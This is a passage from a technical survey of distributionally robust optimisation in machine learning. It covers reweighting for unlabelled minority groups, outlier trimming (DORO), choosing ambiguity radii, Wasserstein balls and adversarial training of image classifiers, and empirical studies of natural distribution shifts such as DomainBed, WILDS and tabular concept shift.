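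$$\lambda_k' = \lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

expected users from that group. Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the risk rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers.

Even a fair starting point can be unstable under ERM. Suppose one group's data all equal −1, the other's all equal 1, and the model predicts a single number with squared loss. With equal groups, ERM predicts 0 and both have risk 1. Suppose also that in each round a fraction $e^{-R_k}$ of group $k$ stays and equal numbers of newcomers join the two groups. If one group happens to make up 51% of the users, the prediction moves towards its value by 0.02, a slightly larger fraction of its members stay, and its share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. The imbalance initially grows by roughly a tenth each round.

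DRO counters this because examples below the loss threshold don't affect the objective, so a slight improvement for a group that is already well served gains nothing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if the worst-case risk stays low enough in every round, no group falls below the minimum share used to set the radius, and the guarantee carries over to the next round. They concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

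In a simulation with two equal groups, a single linear boundary classified both well, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than chance on the other. One group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ERM, but stayed around 80% under DRO. When the minority group was only 1% of the data, DRO still classified about 75% of that group correctly.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested an autocomplete system with people. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. Crowd workers retyped tweets using one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, the researchers simulated how the user population would change. DRO raised the median satisfaction of minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 and their retention from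 70% to 85%, while both measures fell only slightly for the majority.

This is good evidence that reweighting can help an unlabelled minority, and the models were too simple to fit everyone perfectly. However, the long-run user numbers come from a simulation, and the workers typed tweets that the researchers had assigned. The minority also ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because users valued completions of slang more than those of common words, a preference the training loss did not capture. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

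### Why mislabelled examples attract weight

A model that has learned the right pattern has a high loss on mislabelled examples. The adversary cannot distinguish these from examples of a neglected minority, which also have high losses, so it raises the weight of both. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the reweighted data. With 1% wrong labels, that is 5% when $\alpha=0.2$, 20% when $\alpha=0.05$ and 100% when $\alpha=0.01$. Lowering $\alpha$ to protect smaller groups therefore means training on a larger proportion of errors. The noisy laboratory had a similar effect, but there the designer knew which source was noisy.

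In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, a small dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and $\chi^2$ training both gave lower accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods got much worse.

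The flipped labels are the clearer evidence, because removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes correctly labelled people whose behaviour is hard to predict. Some of them may belong to the groups that DRO is meant to protect.

### Two meanings of robustness

The field of robust statistics gives the opposite advice about high losses, which is to reduce their influence. Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by timing. In DRO, the data are sound and the distribution changes after the designer has chosen the model, so the designer prepares for the worst. In robust statistics, something corrupted the data before the choice, so the designer looks for a plausible clean version:

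$$\text{DRO: } \min_\theta\max_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)],\qquad \text{robust statistics: } \min_\theta\min_{Q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

The inner maximum gives more weight to examples the model fits badly, and the inner minimum gives them less. A dataset can need both if some labels are wrong and the population will also change. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

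DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) combines the two by trimming before reweighting. In each training batch, it sorts the losses, drops the highest fraction $\epsilon$ and applies CVaR or the $\chi^2$ objective to the rest. In a batch of 100 with $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it ignores the example with the highest loss and trains on roughly the next ten.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if the mean square of the loss is at most $\sigma^2$, the minimiser of the CVaR version comes within order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the best CVaR achievable on the clean distribution. No method can improve on this order in general. Their bound on the worst group's risk is weaker. It is the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and $3\sigma\alpha^{-1}\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}$. On CelebA the smallest group's share $\alpha$ is about 0.008, and Zhai and colleagues guess that the noise fraction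 $\epsilon$ is about 0.005. The second quantity is then about $27\sigma$, which is too large to be informative.

The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | $\chi^2$ | $\chi^2$ with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
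| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming helped in every case, though some differences are within the margin of error. On CelebA, plain CVaR already gained 12 points over ERM without group labels in training, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Trimming also made training steadier. With CVaR on CelebA, average accuracy varied between passes through the data with a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and trimming reduced this to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ERM. (These figures are not comparable with group DRO's on CelebA, because Zhai and colleagues used 16 overlapping groups.)

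Trimming can also discard the people it is supposed to protect. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the program drops more CelebA examples than the smallest group contains, so it could remove that entire group from training if the group has the highest losses.

Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose $\alpha$, $\epsilon$ and the stopping point. They tried several ways of choosing these without group labels and found none satisfactory.

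Later work also limits the influence of the highest losses. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a smoother criterion that does not optimise for a strict worst case, because that criterion also overemphasises outliers. Kumar and colleagues keep every example but cap its weight. They weight an example with loss $\ell$ by $\exp(\min(\ell,\tau)/(\tau+1))$, where $\tau$ is the cap on the loss, so no example counts more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

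They tested this by flipping labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary training reached 76.8% accuracy, an uncapped Kullback–Leibler method reached 58.7% and varied greatly between runs, and the capped method reached 90.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the uncapped method reached 63.9%, well above ordinary training's 50.9% and close to the capped method's 64.6%. So reweighting does not always reduce accuracy when labels are wrong, even without a cap. The cap also does not fully explain the gains over ordinary training, because mislabelled examples still get at least as much weight as the others.

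On data without added noise, the capped method improved average scores slightly. It raised the score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 80.1 to 82.1, and accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 78.4% to 79.1%. On DomainBed, which tests models on kinds of images absent from training, adding it to an existing method raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.6%.

### Choosing the radius

Blanchet and colleagues point out that when the data are continuous, a divergence ball around the training examples never contains the true distribution, because it contains only reweightings of the sample. The usual advice, to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, therefore cannot work. A designer concerned about sampling error can instead choose a ball that contains some distribution whose best model is also the best model for the true distribution, which again leads to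 a radius of order $1/n$. If the concern is a shift in use, Blanchet and colleagues say the radius also depends on how much risk the decision maker will accept.

Setting the radius from the smallest group's share is more concrete but can fail when labels are noisy. On CelebA, trimmed training gave the best worst-group accuracy at $\alpha=0.25$, about thirty times the smallest group's true share of 0.008. The larger $\alpha$ may work better because it reduces $\epsilon/\alpha$, the outliers' share of the worst-case data. If 0.5% of the examples are outliers with the highest losses, they make up more than 60% of the worst 0.8% of the data but only 2% of the worst 25%.

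Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose choosing the radius by comparing what it gains with what it costs. They define worst-case sensitivity as the rate at which a decision's worst-case cost rises when the ball starts to grow from zero:

$$S=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\sup_{Q\in\,\mathcal U_r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{g(r)},$$

where $g(r)$ is $\sqrt r$ for smooth divergences. For those, $S$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost, the same quantity as in the penalty derived above. They treat it as a second objective, so a designer can solve the problem for many radii, plot average cost against sensitivity and choose a point on the curve.

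Their main example is a retailer who buys an item for 2, sells it for 10 and pays a penalty of 4 for each customer who finds none left. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. A $\chi^2$ ball with radius 0.114, in their scaling, reduced the sensitivity from 211 to 190 (about 10%), but it also reduced expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3 (22%). Gotoh and colleagues consider this a large loss of profit for the reduction in sensitivity and suggest changing the business instead. At a fixed order of 44 items, a contract to return unsold stock reduced the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing the expected profit, assuming the supplier charges exactly what the contract is worth on average.

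Different balls can shift a decision in opposite directions. The retailer who minimises average cost orders 24 items. With a larger $\chi^2$ ball the order rises to 44, which reduces the losses on days of exceptional demand. With CVaR over the worst 69% of cases it falls to 18. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the CVaR adversary mostly removes the best outcomes and spreads their weight evenly over the rest, so its sensitivity is the gap between the average cost and the lowest cost. Ordering less narrows that gap but increases the losses on the worst days.

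Sensitivity describes small departures from the training distribution, so it may be a poor guide to a large shift. It also adds little when a classifier is judged by its error rate $e$. Under a smooth divergence, sensitivity is then proportional to $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, so below 50% error the more accurate classifier always has the lower sensitivity. A designer who wants to see a trade-off has to plot the surrogate loss or the spread of errors between known groups.

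## Changing the inputs: transport balls and adversarial examples

Reweighting sharp training images cannot prepare a model for a camera that produces slightly blurred ones. A transport ball can include the blurred images because it lets the adversary alter the examples themselves. Adversarial training, the best-known defence against small changes designed to fool a neural network, solves a closely related problem.

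### Moving examples at a cost

The simplest transport distance ($p=1$) multiplies the share of probability moved by the distance it travels. Suppose the training data are four points on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with weight 0.25. Moving the last point from 3 to 5 gives a transport distance of $0.25\times 2=0.5$, and so does shifting all four points by 0.5. Both new distributions therefore lie in a transport ball of radius 0.5. No divergence ball of any radius contains either of them, because they put weight on points that never occurred in training.

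A transport adversary can put weight on any possible input, as long as the weight is small enough. Moving a thousandth of the probability a distance of 500 adds 0.5 to the transport distance, as much as moving all of it a distance of 0.5. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) count this ability among the main attractions of transport balls, because they are concerned with "black swans", inputs unlike any training example that could have devastating consequences.

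For the same reason, a transport ball around the sample can contain the true distribution even when the data are continuous, but its radius may have to be large. In general, the distance between the true distribution and the closest distribution on $N$ points shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. At best, a hundred times as much data reduces the distance to 10% of its former value with two coordinates, and to 63% with ten. Even a small colour image has thousands of coordinates.

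### The dual problem

The adversary's problem has a dual with a simple interpretation:

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\gamma\, d(z,\hat z_i)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

$\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport. For a fixed $\gamma$, the adversary can treat each training example $\hat z_i$ separately and move it to wherever the loss minus the transport penalty is highest. An adversary that stays within the transport limit incurs a total penalty of at most $\gamma\rho^p$, so its expected loss cannot exceed the expression in braces for any $\gamma$. By the duality theorem, the best choice of $\gamma$ makes the two sides equal. This replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with one search per training example and a search over $\gamma$.

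These searches have an exact solution for a linear classifier. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x$. The margin $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, $L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$, rises by at most 1 when the margin falls by 1. Moving the input a distance of 1 lowers the margin by at most $\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm used to measure distance.

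If the price is at least $\|w\|_*$, no move is worth its cost. If the price is lower, the adversary's net gain grows without limit as it moves an example further away. The best price is therefore $\|w\|_*$ itself, and the worst-case loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\big)+\rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

This is the ordinary loss plus the radius times a penalty on the weights. The result requires $p=1$, inputs that can take any value, and an adversary that cannot change labels. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is the length of the weight vector. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which statisticians often use because it sets many weights to exactly zero.

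*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao and Chen, 2017) extended the link beyond linear models. It showed that, for a broad class of losses, the robust objective is asymptotically the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. Training therefore favours models whose loss varies little when the input changes.

### One point, two distances

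Suppose a linear classifier has weights $(3,4)$ and a point with label 1 has margin 0.6. A change $(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ to the input changes the margin by $3\delta_1+4\delta_2$. The most harmful change of Euclidean length 0.1 is $(-0.06,-0.08)$, which points directly opposite the weights and lowers the margin by $0.18+0.32=0.5$. This leaves a margin of 0.1, so no change of this length can alter the prediction.

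If the adversary may instead change each coordinate by up to 0.1, it will choose $(-0.1,-0.1)$, which lowers the margin by 0.7 to −0.1 and makes the prediction wrong. Multiplying the dual norms, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ and $3+4=7$, by 0.1 gives the same reductions, 0.5 and 0.7. A claim that this classifier withstands changes of size 0.1 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how size is measured.

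In this example the square of permitted coordinate changes contains the whole Euclidean disc, so a guarantee for the square would also cover the disc. In the usual image benchmarks, neither kind of guarantee implies the other. An image in CIFAR-10, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. One common test, written $\ell_\infty$, limits the change in each number to 8/255, or about 0.031. Another, written $\ell_2$, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5. Changing every number by 8/255 respects the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 respects the $\ell_2$ limit but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

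### Adversarial training

No formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so training has to search for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that most later work builds on:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner search looks for a harmful change to one image. It repeats the step

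$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y)\big),$$

which moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The operation $\Pi$ then brings the result back within the permitted distance of the original image. The outer step updates the network by ordinary gradient descent, using the altered image in place of the original. With a linear classifier, the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere, so one large enough step finds the exact worst case, as in the move to $(-0.1,-0.1)$.

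Adversarial training limits how far each example can move, whereas an ordinary transport ball sets one limit for the whole distribution. The two kinds of limit can give very different worst cases. In their later survey, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case under separate limits equals the worst case over a transport ball with $p=\infty$, whose radius limits how far any of the probability can move.

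Suppose the weights are again $(3,4)$, every training example has a margin of 3, and the loss is $\max(0,1-m)$ for margin $m$. With a Euclidean limit of 0.1 per example, every margin falls to 2.5 and the loss stays at zero. With $p=1$ and a shared budget of 0.1, the adversary can move 1% of the examples a distance of 10. Their margins fall by 50 and their losses rise to 48, so the average loss is 0.48. If the adversary moves a smaller share of the examples further, the average loss can approach 0.5, the penalty in the formula above. Pixel values have a limited range, so an adversary cannot move images arbitrarily far.

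The quality of the defence depends on the inner search. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a much worse change, though it cannot rule out isolated ones. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which are very common.

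Training with a search that is too weak can produce a network that appears robust but resists only the changes that search can find. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with a single-step search. With a limit of 4/255, the network classified 61.58% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With a limit of 8/255, it classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

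The choice of attack also affects measured robustness. The paper's improved single-step method scored 51.31% against a 50-step gradient search but 42.43% against AutoAttack, so the easier test overstated its robustness by nearly nine points.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

An example shows why robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered data. Suppose an image has 100 faint details that each average 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. A single detail is a poor clue to the class, but the noise in the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so classifying by that average is correct 97.7% of the time. An adversary who can shift each detail by 0.03 can move the first class's average from 0.02 to −0.01 and do the reverse for the other class, which lowers accuracy to about 16%.

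Suppose the image also contains one large feature that is right 90% of the time and that a shift of 0.03 cannot obscure. A classifier that has to withstand the adversary must rely on this large feature, and so loses nearly eight percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

Papers on robust training often leave out this loss of accuracy because they don't report how accurate an ordinary network of the same design is. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives average accuracies in per cent and average gaps in percentage points.

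| Test | Models | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to a similar ordinary network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

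Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources and did not retrain the networks, so the gaps also reflect differences in training recipes and data. For about half the models, no figure was available for the exact design, so Bunzel used one for a related network. Even so, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two comparisons, by about 0.4 points each time. These exceptions suggest that the loss of accuracy is usual but can be avoided.

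Adversarially trained networks also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy than ordinary ones. The permitted changes are tiny compared with the difference between any two photographs. A large network can therefore learn to resist every permitted change to its training images and still fail on altered versions of new images. The ambiguity set is a ball around the training images, and a ball this small is unlikely to contain the distribution that produced them.

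### Changes outside the training set

Słowik and Bottou's theorem for infinite families implies that the robust solution is a stationary point of ordinary training on some distribution of images. That distribution, and so the right choice of training images, depends on which changes the designer counts as invisible. Słowik and Bottou think neither a narrow nor a broad definition of "invisible" is satisfactory.

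A network trained against a narrow set of perturbations, such as small changes to each pixel, may still be fooled by other changes that people cannot see. A broad set may include changes that would confuse a person too, and these can dominate the maximum, as the bad camera did. Calibration constants could correct for this, but finding them would require training a separate model for each of infinitely many perturbations. Słowik and Bottou conclude that DRO moves the difficulty into the choice of perturbations. They suspect that the approach may be fundamentally flawed without a reliable measure of what people perceive as similar.

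*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) supports their concern about perception. It compared robust ImageNet classifiers with human judgements and found that resisting small pixel changes did not ensure that a classifier sorted images as people do.

Early experiments found that robustness carried over unevenly to natural corruptions, such as blur, noise and poor contrast. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), networks trained on a few corruptions were mostly robust only to those. Adversarially trained networks became less robust to corruptions that change an image smoothly, such as altered contrast. Such changes can far exceed the adversary's $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Halving the contrast around mid-grey moves a pixel from 0.9 to 0.7, more than six times that limit.

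Robustness to common corruptions also depends on the training method. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) found that models trained with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, were significantly less accurate on corrupted images than models trained in the ordinary way. The paper's own adversarial method improved accuracy on most of the corruptions, especially glass blur and two kinds of noise.

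*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) tested a method tuned for corruptions on three other shifts. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points on photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong and by 1.1 points on images with artificial textures, but fell by 0.1 points on drawings and other renditions. The paper concluded that no method was best on every shift and that gains were small unless training included the target shift.

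*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a network against 21 types of attack, one at a time, for three passes through the data each, and recorded how its robustness to every type changed. Training against pixel changes limited by a norm, such as $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, helped against most "semantic" attacks, a group that includes natural corruptions, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to the norm-limited ones. All the changes in accuracy summed to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains.

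These results are hard to reduce to a general rule. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses data with a spurious correlation, such as the one between bird type and background in Waterbirds. It finds that the effect of adversarial training under a shift depends strongly on how well the features separate the classes. The paper analyses a simplified, two-stage form of training and notes that separability is difficult to measure in real data.

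Text has the same problem. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model robust to word substitutions can still be vulnerable to paraphrases or changes in individual characters. Defending against one class of attack sometimes increases vulnerability to another.

### Training against several perturbation sets

The most direct response to this evidence is to enlarge the set, either by averaging the losses from several kinds of attack or by training on the worst of them. *Generalist++* (2025) lists four such existing methods. One, Multi Steepest Descent, considers a step under each norm at every stage of the inner search and takes the most harmful one.

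The usual measure of success is union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack, so it cannot exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack. *S2O* (2026) builds on an existing method for three norms, the third being $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. It adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union accuracy to date on CIFAR-10 for two choices of limits.

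Published figures need careful reading because *Generalist++* uses the same name for the average of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ accuracies. A network with 40% on one and 80% on the other would score 60% by that definition and at most 40% by the strict one. Even the strict measure covers only the norms and limits in the test.

### Certified bounds

A second reply is to prove a bound instead of relying on attacks. Sinha and colleagues do this by fixing the price $\gamma$ in the dual problem and leaving the radius open. Training then minimises the average over the examples $z_i$ of

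$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_z\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of a move, usually a squared distance. If the loss is a smooth function of the input and the price is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and gradient ascent reliably finds it. The network must use smooth activations instead of ReLUs. Training takes five to ten times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial methods.

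The dual then bounds the worst-case expected loss from above at every radius $\rho$ by $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$. For example, if $\gamma = 2$ and the average is 0.3, the worst-case expected loss at radius 0.05 is at most 0.4. Adding a term for sampling error extends the bound from the training sample to the distribution that generated it, a guarantee that ordinary adversarial training does not offer.

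The guarantee is useful mainly for small changes, because a large transport penalty corresponds to a small radius. It bounds the average loss over a distribution, so it doesn't certify that any particular image will keep its correct label.

### More data, larger networks and current results

Defenders also expect more data and larger networks to help. More examples should narrow the train-test gap, although the $N^{-1/m}$ rate suggests that data alone may close it slowly. The case for larger networks goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. A robust decision boundary has to stay some distance from every training image, so its shape can be much more complicated than that of a boundary that only separates the classes. Their best networks in 2017 reached 46% accuracy under attack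 on CIFAR-10 and more than 89% on MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, a very large network from 2024, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit. Smaller networks do far worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists another 2026 method that gave a mid-sized network 86.36% accuracy on unaltered images and between 48% and 61% under various attacks. The paper's own method raised a small network's accuracy against a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

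Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A hybrid of this kind had the highest accuracy on these images of all the robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ test, 4.27 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.5%. The most robust model was 5.9 points below, and small changes to the pixels still make it misclassify about one image in four.

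## Shifts measured between real places and years

A worst-case method's guarantee holds only for test distributions inside its ambiguity set. Testing whether such sets contain the shifts that occur in practice requires naturally occurring shifts, rather than constructed ones such as the edited photographs in Waterbirds. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have studied such natural shifts by comparing data from different hospitals, states and years.

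### Unseen domains and a new hospital

In domain generalisation, a model trains on data from several known sources, called domains, and must then work on a domain that contributed no data. By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for this, but had tested them with different networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They ran ERM and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network learns from three of these styles and must then classify images in the fourth.

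ERM's average accuracy on the unseen domains was 67.0%. The best specialised method reached 67.2%, and group DRO, with each training domain as a group, reached 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning explain why ERM did better than in earlier papers.

These figures come from networks tuned on held-out data from the training domains. The choice of tuning data mattered most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. Every method scored about 52% when tuned on the training domains. With tuning on data from the test domain, ERM reached 58.5%, group DRO 61.2%, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain, 70.2%. Robust training could therefore help with this shift, but tuning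 on the training domains did not find the settings that worked.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. In one of them, Camelyon17, the task is to classify small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients by whether they contain tumour. The training patches come from three hospitals and the test patches from another. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work suggests that this is the main source of variation. ERM correctly classified 93.2% of held-out patches from the training hospitals, but only 70.3% of those from the new hospital. The two figures use different test images, so some of the gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify.

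Group DRO reached 68.4% at the new hospital, which is no real difference from ERM because repeated runs of either method varied by more than six points. Across the benchmark, group DRO scored below ERM on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. CivilComments is the only one of the ten where the shift changes only the proportions of groups seen in training, which is the shift group DRO guards against. It does not guard against the shift to the new hospital, which has its own staining, so its data are not a mixture of data from the three training hospitals.

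Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which ERM loses accuracy, so their results do not show how often a shift matters. They also examined several real shifts that did little harm, such as those between categories of product review.

### What pretrained models changed

Models pretrained on much larger collections of images now do far better on some of these tests. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted a linear classifier to features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web. With a large version of CLIP, plain ERM on the pooled domains averaged 98.59% on PACS, compared with 85.7% in DomainBed. The paper's method, which also gives the classifier information about the domain, scored the same, but it beat ERM by 1.4 points with one small pretrained model.

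CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many cartoons and sketches, so a sketch is hardly an unseen domain for it. Less familiar images are still difficult. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports that retraining the whole network works best on hard datasets such as TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera locations. Accuracy on such large shifts was still only around 60%.

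Specialised training still has a mixed record. According to *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), many domain-generalisation methods do not consistently beat ERM under fair tuning, while combining several models often helps substantially. But in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), ordinary ERM fine-tuning of a pretrained biomedical model did significantly worse on every dataset than the paper's own method, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

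### Dividing a fall in accuracy

Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, should be more common in tables than in images. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it, wherever it was taken, but a row in a census table contains only a few facts about a person, and how those facts relate to income depends on local conditions that the table omits.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured shifts between real places and years in five tabular datasets. Three come from a large US census survey and are used to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house, or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes and whether a road accident is severe. A model learns from data for one state, city or year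 and makes predictions for another. The study compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

To find out why accuracy fell, Liu and colleagues used a decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ the target. Write $\ell_P(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the source relation, and $\ell_Q(x)$ for the same under the target relation. Let $S$ be a distribution over inputs with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is high only for inputs that are common in both places. Then

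$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]}_{\text{label relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

The middle term compares the same inputs under the two relations, so it measures concept shift. The outer terms measure covariate shift.

Suppose 80% of workers in the source have office jobs and 20% have manual jobs, and these proportions are reversed in the target. The model's error rates are 10% for office workers and 20% for manual workers in the source, and 15% and 30% in the target. Its overall error rises from 12% to 27%. The shared distribution $S$ contains equal numbers of both kinds of worker, with an error of 15% under the source relation and 22.5% under the target relation. The three terms are therefore 3 points (from the source to $S$),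 7.5 points (from the change of relation on $S$) and 4.5 points (from $S$ to the target), so concept shift accounts for half of the increase.

The table shows the seven cases that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate the range. The last column gives $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line predicts a configuration's target accuracy from its source accuracy. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

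| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi rides | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
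| Health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues created the last case artificially by resampling Californians by age, because almost all their natural shifts were mainly concept shifts. Their study covered 169 pairs of places or years. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, concept shift caused over half of the fall in 87.2% (the paper's introduction gives 80%). In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed 7,650 pairs from three tabular datasets and again found concept shift more common, whereas covariate shift dominates in image data.

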